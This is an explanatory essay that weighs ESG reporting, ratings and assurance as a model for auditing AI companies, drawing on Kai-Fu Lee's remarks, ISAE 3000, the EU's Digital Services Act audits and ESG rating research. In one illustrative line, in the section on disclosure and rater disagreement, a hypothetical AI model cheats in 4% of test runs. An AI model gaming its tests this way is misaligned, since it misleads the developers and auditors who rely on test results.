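# ESG reporting, ratings and sustainability assurance as a model for AI audits

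## Kai-Fu Lee's proposal and the three parts of ESG oversight

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) is a label for company conduct that financial accounts do not measure. It includes carbon emissions, labour practices, human rights in supply chains, executive pay and diversity. Over roughly the past two decades, an ESG oversight industry has developed. Companies publish reports on their own conduct, rating firms score them, and accountants check some of the reported information. Companies began much of this voluntarily, in response to investors who wanted to know about risks that the accounts left out, but the law now requires some of it, especially in the European Union.

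Outsiders who want to monitor AI companies have a similar problem. If a developer says that its hiring software treats men and women alike, or that its news feed keeps out fabricated stories, they have little evidence to check the claim. An AI audit compares how a system behaves with a stated expectation. People disagree about who should conduct these audits, what standard they should use, and whether ESG is a good model for them.

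### What Lee proposed

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the venture-capital firm Sinovation Ventures and once headed Google China, argued for applying the ESG model to AI on the Eye on AI podcast on 11 August 2021. He said that audits would make sense because a government cannot evaluate every company in person, and that ESG had "generally been successful" in guiding corporations towards good behaviour. He argued that the same approach, with third-party watchdogs and shareholders who "started to care", would give AI "a self-monitoring mechanism that could work perhaps even better than regulations".

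That wording comes from a footnote in *Outsider Oversight*, where Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) quote Lee with six cuts, so any qualifications he made in the omitted passages are missing. They disagree with him and think ESG is a warning, because an audit of something so broad can become cheap talk, meaning a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check.

Gordon (2021) provides independent evidence that Lee had the comparison in mind that week. *Employees may need to keep up ‘the pretense of working’*, Gordon's *Fortune* article of 12 August about a virtual event, reported that Lee wanted metrics for AI systems similar to ESG indicators, so that AI ethics would become "regularly measured things". The emphasis was different, though, because these metrics would help companies judge their own systems, and Gordon describes Lee as trusting developers to regulate themselves.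 Lee also suggested that AI engineers take something like the Hippocratic oath.

In October 2021 Lee gave a fuller account to the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO World's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*. He does not mention ESG by name there, but he describes two versions of this kind of oversight. In the first, a government that suspects bad behaviour audits the company's AI, much as the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns. It cannot afford to audit everyone, so it audits a small share and relies on fear of an audit to deter the rest. In the second, a third-party watchdog runs standardized tests on all the companies and publishes the results every month. Companies that do badly are publicly shamed, and their brands lose value.

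Occasional government audits deter misconduct only if the penalty is large enough to make up for the low odds of an audit. Suppose the government audits one company in fifty each year and always catches misconduct in the companies it checks. A company that cares only about money will then behave only if the penalty is more than fifty times what it gains from misconduct. Lee did not name a penalty. The watchdog tests every company, so it does not need a larger penalty to make up for low odds, but it cannot fine anyone and depends entirely on its audience caring about the results. Lee did not say who would pay for the watchdog.

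Bremmer immediately questioned the comparison with tax audits. A tax audit establishes whether someone has broken rules about what they owe. For an AI audit, he asked, "what would be the baseline rule that you could have broken?" Lee agreed that somebody would first have to establish what is unacceptable, and gave two examples: knowingly creating a biased system, and knowingly allowing too large a percentage of fake news or deepfakes. Bremmer pressed him on disinformation, which some people may regard as opinion. Lee replied that social media companies always make that argument. He said an auditor need not catch every borderline case, and proposed a minimal standard that defines fake news so narrowly that "99.9% of you would agree".

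Starting with a low bar is reasonable because it gives the auditor something definite to test, but a company can clear it and still do most of the things that worry people about it. Lee's examples are also incomplete. "Too large a percentage" needs a number. "Knowingly" is a worse problem, because a standardized test from outside can show that a system is biased but not what anyone at the company knew. In the opening story of *AI 2041*, Lee and Chen's book of short stories about the near future paired with essays on the technology, an insurer's app nudges an Indian family towards healthier habits by adjusting their premium. The premium also rises as the teenage daughter grows closer to a classmate whom other pupils take for a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the old caste order. An insurer could run a system like that without anyone having decided to discriminate, so it might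 escape Lee's rule.

Later in the interview, Bremmer asked whether society would need more paternalistic government. Lee answered that "regulations are clearly needed", though he did not think regulation was the only thing that would tame the technology. This is compatible with his podcast remarks, where he said that watchdogs and shareholders could perhaps work better than regulation if shareholders cared, but did not say that they could replace it. His tax-style audit also presupposes a law that companies could break.

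Lee's descriptions of *AI 2041* also combine regulation with other remedies. He told Bremmer that the book discusses government regulation as one way of pushing companies to change their behaviour. In his summary of the book for Next Big Idea Club, he wrote that new technology and "strategic regulation" together should deal with most of the problems AI causes. He seems to have cared most about a different business model. On The Jordan Harbinger Show in September 2021, he said that the ultimate way out was to build apps that measure and serve their users' long-term good, such as knowledge or happiness, and he told Bremmer that people would pay a subscription for one. In 2023, he wrote in a foreword to the paperback that regulation "will always lag behind innovation". ESG-style oversight was one of several ideas for him, and he never worked it out in detail in these interviews.

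### A report, a rating and an assurance opinion

Lee said that ESG had been successful but did not say which part he meant. The label covers three products, and different people make and pay for each one.

| | Who produces it | Who usually pays | Who reads it | An AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESG report | The company itself | The company | Investors, regulators, customers, campaigners | The system card that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its own tests |
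| ESG rating | An outside rating firm, such as MSCI | Mostly investors who subscribe, though some raters charge the rated company | Fund managers, and companies curious about their rivals | The AI Safety Index, in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades leading developers |
| Assurance opinion | An accounting firm or another independent practitioner | The company | Readers of the ESG report who wonder whether to believe it | The yearly independent audit that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of the largest online platforms and search engines |

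Suppose a cement maker writes in its ESG report that it emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. An assurance practitioner looks at fuel invoices and meter readings, checks that the company applied its stated method of calculation, and publishes a conclusion on whether the figure meets the stated criteria. Most practitioners follow an international standard called ISAE 3000, which allows a stronger and a weaker form of conclusion. A rating firm judges whether 100,000 tonnes is a lot for a cement maker, which is not part of the practitioner's job. It compares the figure with those of other cement makers, adds what it knows about accidents, pay and board members, and combines everything into one score, possibly without ever visiting the plant.

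A heavy polluter can receive a clean assurance opinion if it reports its pollution correctly, and a company with an excellent rating may have published figures that nobody checked. Similarly, if an AI developer reports that its chatbot refused 98% of requests for help with building a weapon, an assurance practitioner could confirm that the developer ran the test as described and got that result. Somebody else would have to decide whether 98% is good enough and whether it was the right test.

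Lee's monthly watchdog is closest to a rating, since its purpose is to let the public compare companies. It would be more demanding than most ESG ratings, because ESG raters rely heavily on what companies disclose, whereas Lee wanted the watchdog to run its own tests. His tax-style government audit is an inspection backed by state power, and it doesn't closely resemble ESG reporting, ratings or assurance. We therefore can't learn much about his watchdog from how well ESG assurance has worked, or about the value of an auditor's signature from how well ESG ratings have worked.

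### Who carries out the audit

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company, and Raji and colleagues apply the usual three categories to AI. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products, as many in-house AI ethics teams do. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines them, or hires someone else to, generally to check that the supplier is keeping to the contract. For example, a city might test facial recognition software for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines the products, usually against standards set in advance.

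The word "ostensibly" matters because the term "third-party" doesn't specify who picked the auditor, who paid, or who decided what the public would see. Raji and colleagues count as third-party audits both the human rights assessment that Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to carry out on its business in Myanmar in 2018 and a review of a medical AI tool by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the tool goes on sale. Facebook chose its assessor, whereas makers of medical devices do not get to choose the FDA.

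For that reason they also distinguish between internal and external oversight. External overseers have no employment or contract with the company. A consultant hired by the company for a single audit may count as a third party but is not external in this sense. ESG assurance providers are normally hired this way. Journalists and academics who test a system uninvited are external, although people do not usually call their work an audit.

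Raji and colleagues are less careful when they describe Lee. They write in their main text that he claims "internal audits" may be better than regulations, just after defining these as audits that the targeted companies commission, execute, pay for and control. In the footnote to that sentence, however, he speaks of "third party watch dogs". Their paraphrase also omits his "perhaps" and his condition about shareholders. Their reading has some basis, since Lee did call the result a "self-monitoring mechanism", and the self-regulation that Gordon reported the next day is close to what they criticize. But a watchdog that publishes league tables every month is not an internal auditor. The obvious objection to internal audits, that the company controls the auditor, does not apply to a watchdog that the company neither hires nor pays. The objection that ESG is too broad and vague to audit applies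 to both.

### The argument in four premises

Lee's remarks come to an argument with four premises:

1. The state lacks the capacity to examine every AI company.
2. Outsiders can measure how a company and its systems behave.
3. Investors or customers will act on what the outsiders publish.
4. Companies will change their conduct in response.

Lee's critics agree with him about the limits of state capacity. Raji and colleagues write that US regulators currently lack the means to audit algorithms, and they cite the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill that called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission for this reason. They add that the FDA has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical AI. But Lee gave the shortage of staff too much weight, because it does not by itself justify leaving the job to private watchdogs. A legislature can pay for more inspectors,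 and Lee's own comparison with the IRS shows that a state can police a large population by auditing a fraction of it.

Facial recognition is the best case for measurement by outsiders. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial systems but for years did not compare error rates between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an outside audit from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaigning research group, did. From 2019 NIST's own tests made such comparisons too, and showed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. The outsiders had measured a real disparity that the government had missed. But error rates are unusually easy to measure, because a tester can count errors without the company's help. Disinformation, Bremmer's example, is much harder to measure, and ESG raters, who have to weigh emissions against labour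 relations, often disagree with one another.

Lee did not quite claim that investors would act. On the podcast in August, he said "if" they started to care. In October he told Bremmer that internet companies keep maximizing the minutes people spend on their apps because of shareholders and their quarterly expectations, which makes investors part of the problem he had hoped they would fix. He may have noticed the tension, because in that interview the pressure on companies comes from damage to the brand instead. Investors' enthusiasm for ESG has also changed over time. Czarnezki (2025) cites press coverage of how Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, dropped the term for "energy pragmatism" in 2024. Audits could also serve people other than shareholders. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, procurement, due diligence and auditing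 can give AI firms effective incentives. An insurer setting a premium or a hospital choosing a supplier has a direct use for an audit result, which a shareholder in a profitable company may not.

Exposure by outsiders has led some companies to change. Raji and colleagues list voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, congressional hearings, and algorithms that their owners recalled or radically redesigned. Investors are not on the list. The pressure came from courts, legislators and public anger, so some of it came from regulation, which Lee hoped watchdogs might outperform. A monthly score, unlike a lawsuit, would also let companies choose between improving the product and tuning it to the test.

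## What an ISAE 3000 opinion says, and what it said about algorithms

Accountants can use the same standard, ISAE 3000, to check a cement maker's carbon figures and a video site's compliance with EU law, because it governs how the practitioner does the work but doesn't set the requirements the company must meet. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide, issued the current version, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, in 2013. It covers all assurance work except audits and reviews of historical financial information.

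### The steps of an engagement

An ISAE 3000 engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which contains a report that the accounting firm EY prepared under the DSA, Google Ireland is the responsible party and EY is the practitioner. The intended users are Google Ireland, the European Commission and the national regulator. The DSA obliges Google to publish the report. EY nevertheless wrote that nobody other than the intended users should use it, explicitly including YouTube's users, whereas Lee wanted audits that the public would act on.

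The subject matter is what the practitioner measures. For YouTube, it was compliance with 65 obligations between August 2023 and May 2024. Google's managers signed an assertion listing the obligations they thought YouTube had met, and EY then examined that assertion.

To measure anything, the practitioner needs criteria, and under ISAE 3000 suitable criteria have five qualities:

- **Relevance:** they help the intended users make decisions.
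- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that would matter to those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different practitioners who apply them reach reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality:** they are free from bias.
- **Understandability:** readers will not take them in very different ways.

A published method for calculating carbon emissions easily meets the test for suitable criteria, but "the company treats its workers ethically" does not, because two practitioners could study the same factory and disagree. A practitioner who cannot find suitable criteria should normally decline the engagement unless the law requires it.

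*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) lists the main techniques for gathering evidence, which come from financial auditing. Practitioners inspect documents, watch staff carry out a procedure, question managers, ask third parties for confirmation, and repeat procedures themselves. They stop when they have enough evidence to support a conclusion, and they ignore errors that are not material. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people using the report. An error of twenty tonnes in a total of 100,000 would hardly matter to anyone, but it is much harder to say how many late replies to user complaints would be material.

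Finally, the practitioner writes a conclusion. If the company met the criteria except in some limited respect, the conclusion is qualified (an "except for" conclusion). If the failures are pervasive, it is adverse. A practitioner who lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer of opinion.

### One claim at two levels of assurance

Suppose an AI developer claims, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." It hires a practitioner to check this claim for 2026, with the developer's own testing policy as the criteria. The policy defines a test as 200 multiple-choice questions about biology and hacking.

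For reasonable assurance, the practitioner might compare the list of releases with the test records for every model and rerun some of the tests. The conclusion would read roughly: "In our opinion, the developer tested every model for dangerous capabilities before release, in all material respects, in accordance with its testing policy." For limited assurance, the practitioner might interview the head of testing and look at a few records. The conclusion would be: "Based on our procedures and evidence, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer did not, in all material respects, test every model for dangerous capabilities before release in accordance with its testing policy."

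Both conclusions could be true even if the 200 questions are useless, because a model might fail them and still help a determined user who spends a week prompting it. Moving from limited to reasonable assurance makes it more certain that the developer followed its policy, but it doesn't improve the policy. The only safeguard against a bad policy is the requirement for suitable criteria, since a practitioner could object that the policy is neither relevant nor complete. That depends on the practitioner being willing to tell a client that its policy is inadequate.

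Limited assurance is the usual level for ESG reports, and the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires no more than that from the large companies it covers. The directive provided for a later move to reasonable assurance, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping that step. The IAASB has written a separate standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, which allows both levels. According to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from Kenya's institute of accountants (ICPAK), a lack of specific guidance on sustainability topics had led to inconsistent assurance practices. ISSA 5000 builds on ISAE 3000 and takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, although practitioners may adopt it earlier. An audit of an algorithm still falls under ISAE 3000, the general standard.

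### Auditors without a yardstick

The DSA has put that general standard to work on algorithms on a large scale. Its yearly audits apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the auditor, whom the service hires, must give reasonable assurance on each obligation. Nineteen services published the first reports in late 2024, and 17 of those reports used ISAE 3000, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, attributes nine of the audits to EY, four to Deloitte and three to KPMG. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. (That makes only 18. The services that Zornetta lists under EY add up to ten, so nine is probably a slip.)

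The DSA requires platforms to act "promptly" or "without undue delay", and Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain how they interpreted such words. In the Facebook audit, EY instead used the text of the statute as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. Its contract with Meta stated that EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". By Meta's definitions, a decision on a user's complaint is timely if it comes within 72 hours, and a user posts illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year.

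Neither kind of criterion does very well on the IAASB's own test. "Timely" alone isn't reliable, because two auditors could disagree about what counts as timely. Seventy-two hours is reliable, but Meta picked the number, so its neutrality is doubtful. These weaknesses have practical consequences. The DSA requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve this choice. Holznagel points out that EY, which had never worked out what a genuine choice would require, did not treat this as a problem.

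In the accounting firms' defence, when the Commission consulted on the audit rules, large firms warned that leaving the criteria to auditors would make the results harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence. Zornetta blames the rules, because they allow platforms to set benchmarks for their own audits. Holznagel thinks the rules are no excuse, because the law is the criterion and auditors must interpret it to assess compliance. He would welcome some disagreement between auditors, as with lower courts. That seems right for the first year or two, but auditors, unlike courts, have no appeals process to settle their disagreements, so the regulator will eventually have to say what it expects.

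In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, for auditors to use in ISAE 3000 engagements. The criteria cover matters such as robustness, data quality and bias. Because a public authority wrote them, an auditor doesn't need to use the client's own criteria.

### No assurance on the algorithms

The DSA's most ambitious provisions require platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including those from the recommender systems that select what each user sees. EY inspected documentation and code for YouTube's recommender systems and confirmed that the main parameters matched Google's public description. But it declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG made a similar statement about TikTok, as did Deloitte about LinkedIn,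 and Holznagel sees these statements as a surrender.

For some obligations, the disclaimer does little harm. EY can confirm that Google has published the main parameters of a recommender without vouching for the recommender, much as a practitioner can confirm that a developer ran its 200 questions. But it is hard to see how an auditor could judge whether YouTube has done enough about its recommender's risks without a view on how the system is designed and how it behaves.

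The auditors' techniques are also a problem. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had checked the same provisions at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found large differences in method and technical depth. They argue that inspecting a control at one point in time suits a ledger, which works the same way from day to day, but not a system that changes with each user. They cite earlier research that found TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that the explanations existed would have missed that these were false. Solarova and colleagues recommend using simulated users and recording what the algorithm shows them.

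FTI's audit of X shows that auditors could do more under the same law. FTI tested the readability of X's terms and conditions, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of a "robust and effective" risk assessment. It did not use ISAE 3000, and KPMG could not tell which standard it did use. FTI also missed things. X reported 19,828 automated moderation actions for breaches of its terms, but the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained none that X had labelled as automated. Zornetta notes that FTI still found X fully compliant with its duty to submit decisions to that database.

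### How Meta reached 90%

Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its first audit showed full compliance. The table gives the results for Facebook and some other services, using Zornetta's counts. The last two columns show how much the results depend on how one counts obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

| Service | Met | Partly met | Not met | No conclusion | Met, as a share of conclusions | Met, as a share of all |
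|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| YouTube | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 90% | 71% |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 89% | 87% |
| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 68% | 51% |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 | 66% | 41% |

Facebook met 47 of the 52 obligations that received a conclusion, which is 90%. EY reached no conclusion on another 14 because the Commission was investigating them, and with those included the share falls to 71%. Meta did disclose the 14 further down its announcement, but left them out of the percentage. (It gave a single total of 54 conclusions, which matches Instagram's row in Zornetta's table.)

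These 14 obligations included the protection of minors, the ban on deceptive design, and the assessment and reduction of risks to society. EY disclaimed a conclusion on them because, it said, the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner without enough evidence should disclaim, but EY also wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it, and FTI did not skip X's risk assessment when the Commission was investigating that. Holznagel's position is stronger, because an investigation is a reason to test more thoroughly. If auditors skip whatever is under investigation, readers learn least about the obligations of greatest concern to the regulator.

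### Mostly negative opinions

The auditors were still willing to find against the platforms. In the first round, 16 of the 19 overall opinions (84%) were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Another two services received no overall opinion. Only Wikipedia had no negative finding on any obligation.

Some of the findings were embarrassing for the companies. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to Zalando's internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published. Booking.com's records were so poor that Deloitte could not reach a conclusion on 30 obligations. FTI reported that X "declined to engage in a live discussion" about its moderators' qualifications.

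However, the overall opinions sound harsher than they are, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. YouTube met 62 of its 65 obligations and still received a negative opinion, as did X, which failed nine outright. To see which platform complied better, readers have to check the conclusions on individual obligations.

Zornetta notes that the auditors also had few precedents for giving reasonable assurance on qualitative corporate systems, even in ESG, where limited assurance is the norm. One contributor to the Commission's consultation proposed requiring only limited assurance. That would have made the auditors' work easier, but it would not have supplied the missing criteria.

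Counts of the negative findings differ, probably because partial compliance is labelled differently. Zornetta's table lists 39 obligations as "not compliant", about 3% of those that received a conclusion, whereas KPMG puts negative conclusions at 11%. The DSA's audit rules allow three results: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Accountants are used to a middle category, the "except for" conclusion, and the legend in Google's YouTube report describes partial compliance as "negative – except for". Adding Zornetta's 93 "partly compliant" results to the 39 gives 132 out of 1,195, or 11%. Meta could therefore truthfully say that it had received no "adverse" conclusions, although its "except for" findings would count as negative under the DSA's rules.

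### The second and third rounds

The second round, in late 2025, covered 23 services. By KPMG's count, negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% of the total, and fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG is a DSA auditor, so it is partly assessing its own profession's work. Its percentages also leave out obligations without a conclusion, as Meta's did, and four of the 23 services were not in the first round.

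Results improved on some provisions and worsened on others, which the average doesn't show. Negative findings on the recommender system provisions fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% a year earlier, depending on the provision. But those provisions cover what platforms tell users about their recommenders and whether they offer a feed without profiling, so the improvement doesn't show that the recommenders became safer. Negative findings rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly notify people of decisions about content they have reported.

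Two other results make the scores hard to trust as a measure of conduct. Wikipedia went from no negative findings to the highest share of negative findings of any service. Its second report gave verdicts only for whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each verdict to every obligation in the article, which may explain part of the change. X received no negative conclusion on any single obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of Commission investigations. Investigations also affected the audits of Facebook and Instagram, for which the auditor gave no overall opinion.

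Reports from the third round are still coming in. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expected this round to also cover platforms' commitments on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. The Commission has also supplied some of the missing criteria in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with these guidelines. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Holznagel had found this kind of judgement lacking in the first round. Even so, Scott and Jahangir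 caution that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping their users safe.

The same regime will soon apply to a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The same update added Reddit and Roblox as platforms (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Search engines have fewer obligations than platforms, but both must assess and reduce risks to society. In the first round of audits, auditors gave conclusions on 34 obligations for Google Search and 65 for YouTube. A service's obligations begin four months after it is designated, and its first audit must follow within a year of that. OpenAI's auditor should therefore finish by about the end of 2027, and OpenAI will then have up to three months to publish the report.

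## Why ESG ratings disagree, and whether AI ratings would

ESG raters have no common text to start from, unlike auditors of online platforms, who at least start from the same law. Each rating firm decides for itself what good conduct is. More than 140 of these firms existed by 2022, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026).

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six ESG raters gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The raters were KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. The paper gives a figure of 0.99 for credit ratings. A company in Sustainalytics's top tenth could be below average according to other raters.

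Credit raters have an easier job than ESG raters because they all predict the same event, a default, and they work from accounts that follow mature standards. No comparable event shows that an ESG rater was wrong. AI raters have a similar problem, since a lab can be careless for years without a serious accident.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Two raters can disagree for three reasons. They may differ in scope, as when one counts lobbying and the other ignores it. They may measure the same thing differently, with one judging labour practices by staff turnover and the other by court cases over labour disputes. Or they may give the same measurements different weights.

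To separate these, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and estimated how much each category counted towards each rater's overall score. Then they compared the raters in pairs. They calculated the effect of scope from the categories that only one of the two covered. For the categories that both covered, they applied identical weights, so any remaining gap had to come from measurement. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to weight. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

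The split between measurement and scope is less certain than it looks. Under an alternative statistical method in the same paper, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight still mattered little. The "measurement" label also covers disagreements that are close to disagreements about scope. If one rater judges labour practices by counting court cases and another by counting resignations, they have different ideas of what good labour practices are, rather than different readings of the same fact.

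But some of the disagreement does seem to be about plain facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet raters' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. The study also found a halo effect, in which a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in others. This may be because analysts specialize in companies instead of topics, so a good general impression of a company affects every score. Some raters also refuse to give a good score on any question the company left blank.

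### Two AI labs, five rankings

Suppose a rater scores two AI labs out of 10. Lab A gets 8 for testing and 3 for transparency, and lab B gets 4 and 8. If testing counts for 70% of the total, A gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. Other choices give other results:

| What the rater does | Lab A | Lab B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights testing 70%, transparency 30% | 6.5 | 5.2 | A |
| Weights testing 30%, transparency 70% | 4.5 | 6.8 | B |
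| Drops transparency | 8 | 4 | A |
| Drops testing | 3 | 8 | B |
| Weights 70/30, but judges A's testing by results | 3.7 | 5.2 | B |

In the first four rows, A scores 8 for testing because its written policy is impressive. In the last row, the rater checks what A's tests caught and lowers the score to 4.

A reader who has the separate scores can easily settle the disagreement in the first four rows. A leads whenever testing counts for more than five-ninths of the total, so the reader only has to decide whether testing matters that much. The last row is harder because the published scores don't show whether A deserves an 8 or a 4, and someone has to examine the tests to find out. If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, much of their disagreement will be of this kind, and publishing the weights will do little to resolve it.

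### More disclosure, more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They used data from 2004 to 2016 on companies in 69 countries, with ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics. Disagreement also increased about companies whose country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, so it is less likely that some other feature of companies that disclose more explains the pattern.

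Their explanation is that raters have to judge each new figure. If a company publishes its rate of workplace injuries, a rater has to decide whether that rate is good or bad, and there is no agreed benchmark. Similarly, if an AI developer reports that its model cheated in 4% of test runs, one rater may reward the candour and another may penalize the cheating. Disclosure is still useful, because an investor who cares about injuries is better off knowing the figure, but longer system cards won't by themselves produce consistent ratings.

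Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagreed less about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the share of women it employs. They worry that raters will therefore favour inputs. For AI, that would mean scoring lab A on its testing policy because everyone can agree that the policy exists.

### Commercial ties and greenwashing

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, which should give raters less reason to inflate them. But credit raters, which are paid by the companies they rate, have bought several ESG raters. In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) studied Moody's purchase of Vigeo Eiris and S&P's purchase of RobecoSAM's ESG ratings arm. After the purchases, the new owners' existing credit-rating clients received higher ESG ratings, by about 17% of a standard deviation, and the increase was larger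 for clients with closer business ties to the owner. The ratings also seem to have become worse at predicting ESG news, so the increase probably wasn't due to the new owners having better information about their clients.

The bias is small next to ordinary disagreement. With a correlation of 0.54, the gap between two raters' standardized scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.54)), or about 0.96, more than five times the size of the bias. But the bias consistently favours the same group of companies, so it doesn't average out. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* reports that raters also give higher ratings to companies that share an owner with them, and that those whose ratings were initially raised perform worse later.

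Inflated ratings make greenwashing easier, even if the company itself has not lied. Li and colleagues found that the favoured clients issued more green bonds, and at lower cost.

Fund managers have also exaggerated their use of ESG factors. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized Goldman Sachs's fund arm, whose staff had filled in many of their ESG questionnaires after picking the securities. In 2023 the American arm of the German fund manager DWS agreed to pay the SEC $19 million over misleading statements about how it used ESG factors in its research. In both cases the regulator compared public statements with internal practice, which a rater who relies on published documents can't do.

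### What the EU now requires of raters

The European Union responded by regulating the raters in *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024). Raters must disclose information about their methods and manage conflicts of interest. If they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one rating, they must disclose the weights. Rated companies can ask for the data behind their rating and point out factual errors, but they may not influence the method or the result.

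The law lets raters choose their own methods, so two authorised raters can still give the same company opposite ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standard ratings, which they think would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. The right to correct data should help with errors about who chairs the board, and disclosing the weights should help with the 6% of disagreement that comes from them. Raters would still have to decide for themselves what counts as a good injury rate.

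The EU rules have applied since 2 July 2026. Raters generally need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), although small ones can start with a simple registration under a three-year transition (Austrian regulator FMA, *ESG Ratings Regulation*). Firms already in the market had until 2 November to apply (OneStop ESG, *The EU ESG Rating Regulation Is Now Live*, 2026). Britain's regime starts on 29 June 2028 (Wraight, *FCA finalises rules to make ESG rating providers seek authorisation*, 2026).

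The EU law exempts non-profits that publish ratings free of charge and for non-commercial purposes. A free AI safety grade from a campaigning organisation would therefore probably be exempt, even if it counted as an ESG rating.

### Adding AI to ESG analysis

Investors could also add AI to the ESG analysis they already do. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Sung Une Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for this, developed at Australia's national science agency with the fund manager Alphinity. An investor first looks at how a company uses AI and what harm that could do. The investor then checks ten indicators of governance, such as the board's expertise and whether the company has a public policy on responsible AI. Finally, the investor assesses particular risks in detail, such as unfairness or loss of privacy.

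The indicators are mostly inputs, so raters who used them might agree fairly well, for the reason Christensen and colleagues identified. But even inputs can be hard to see from outside. *Achieving Responsible AI Through ESG* (Perera, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40% of the 28 companies interviewed had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10% published one. An investor who relied on public documents would have found a policy at about three companies, when about eleven had one. The true picture is probably worse, because the team invited more than 100 companies and those that declined often said their work on responsible AI was immature.

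The team released the framework and a toolkit in April 2024 and reported "significant attention and positive feedback" from investors. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that any investor sold shares or any company changed a product because of the framework.

### A grade for companies and a test for models

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to an ESG rating. A panel of experts grades developers in six domains, including current harms, governance and information sharing, using published documents, test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The institute then combines these grades into one overall grade for each company. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−.

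The index can compare companies on things that no test of a model would reveal, such as whether they protect whistleblowers. But all three sources of disagreement apply to it. Another panel could add a domain, weight governance more heavily, or look for evidence that a safety plan works where the first panel gave credit for having one. Customers also can't use the overall grade to decide which of a company's models to trust.

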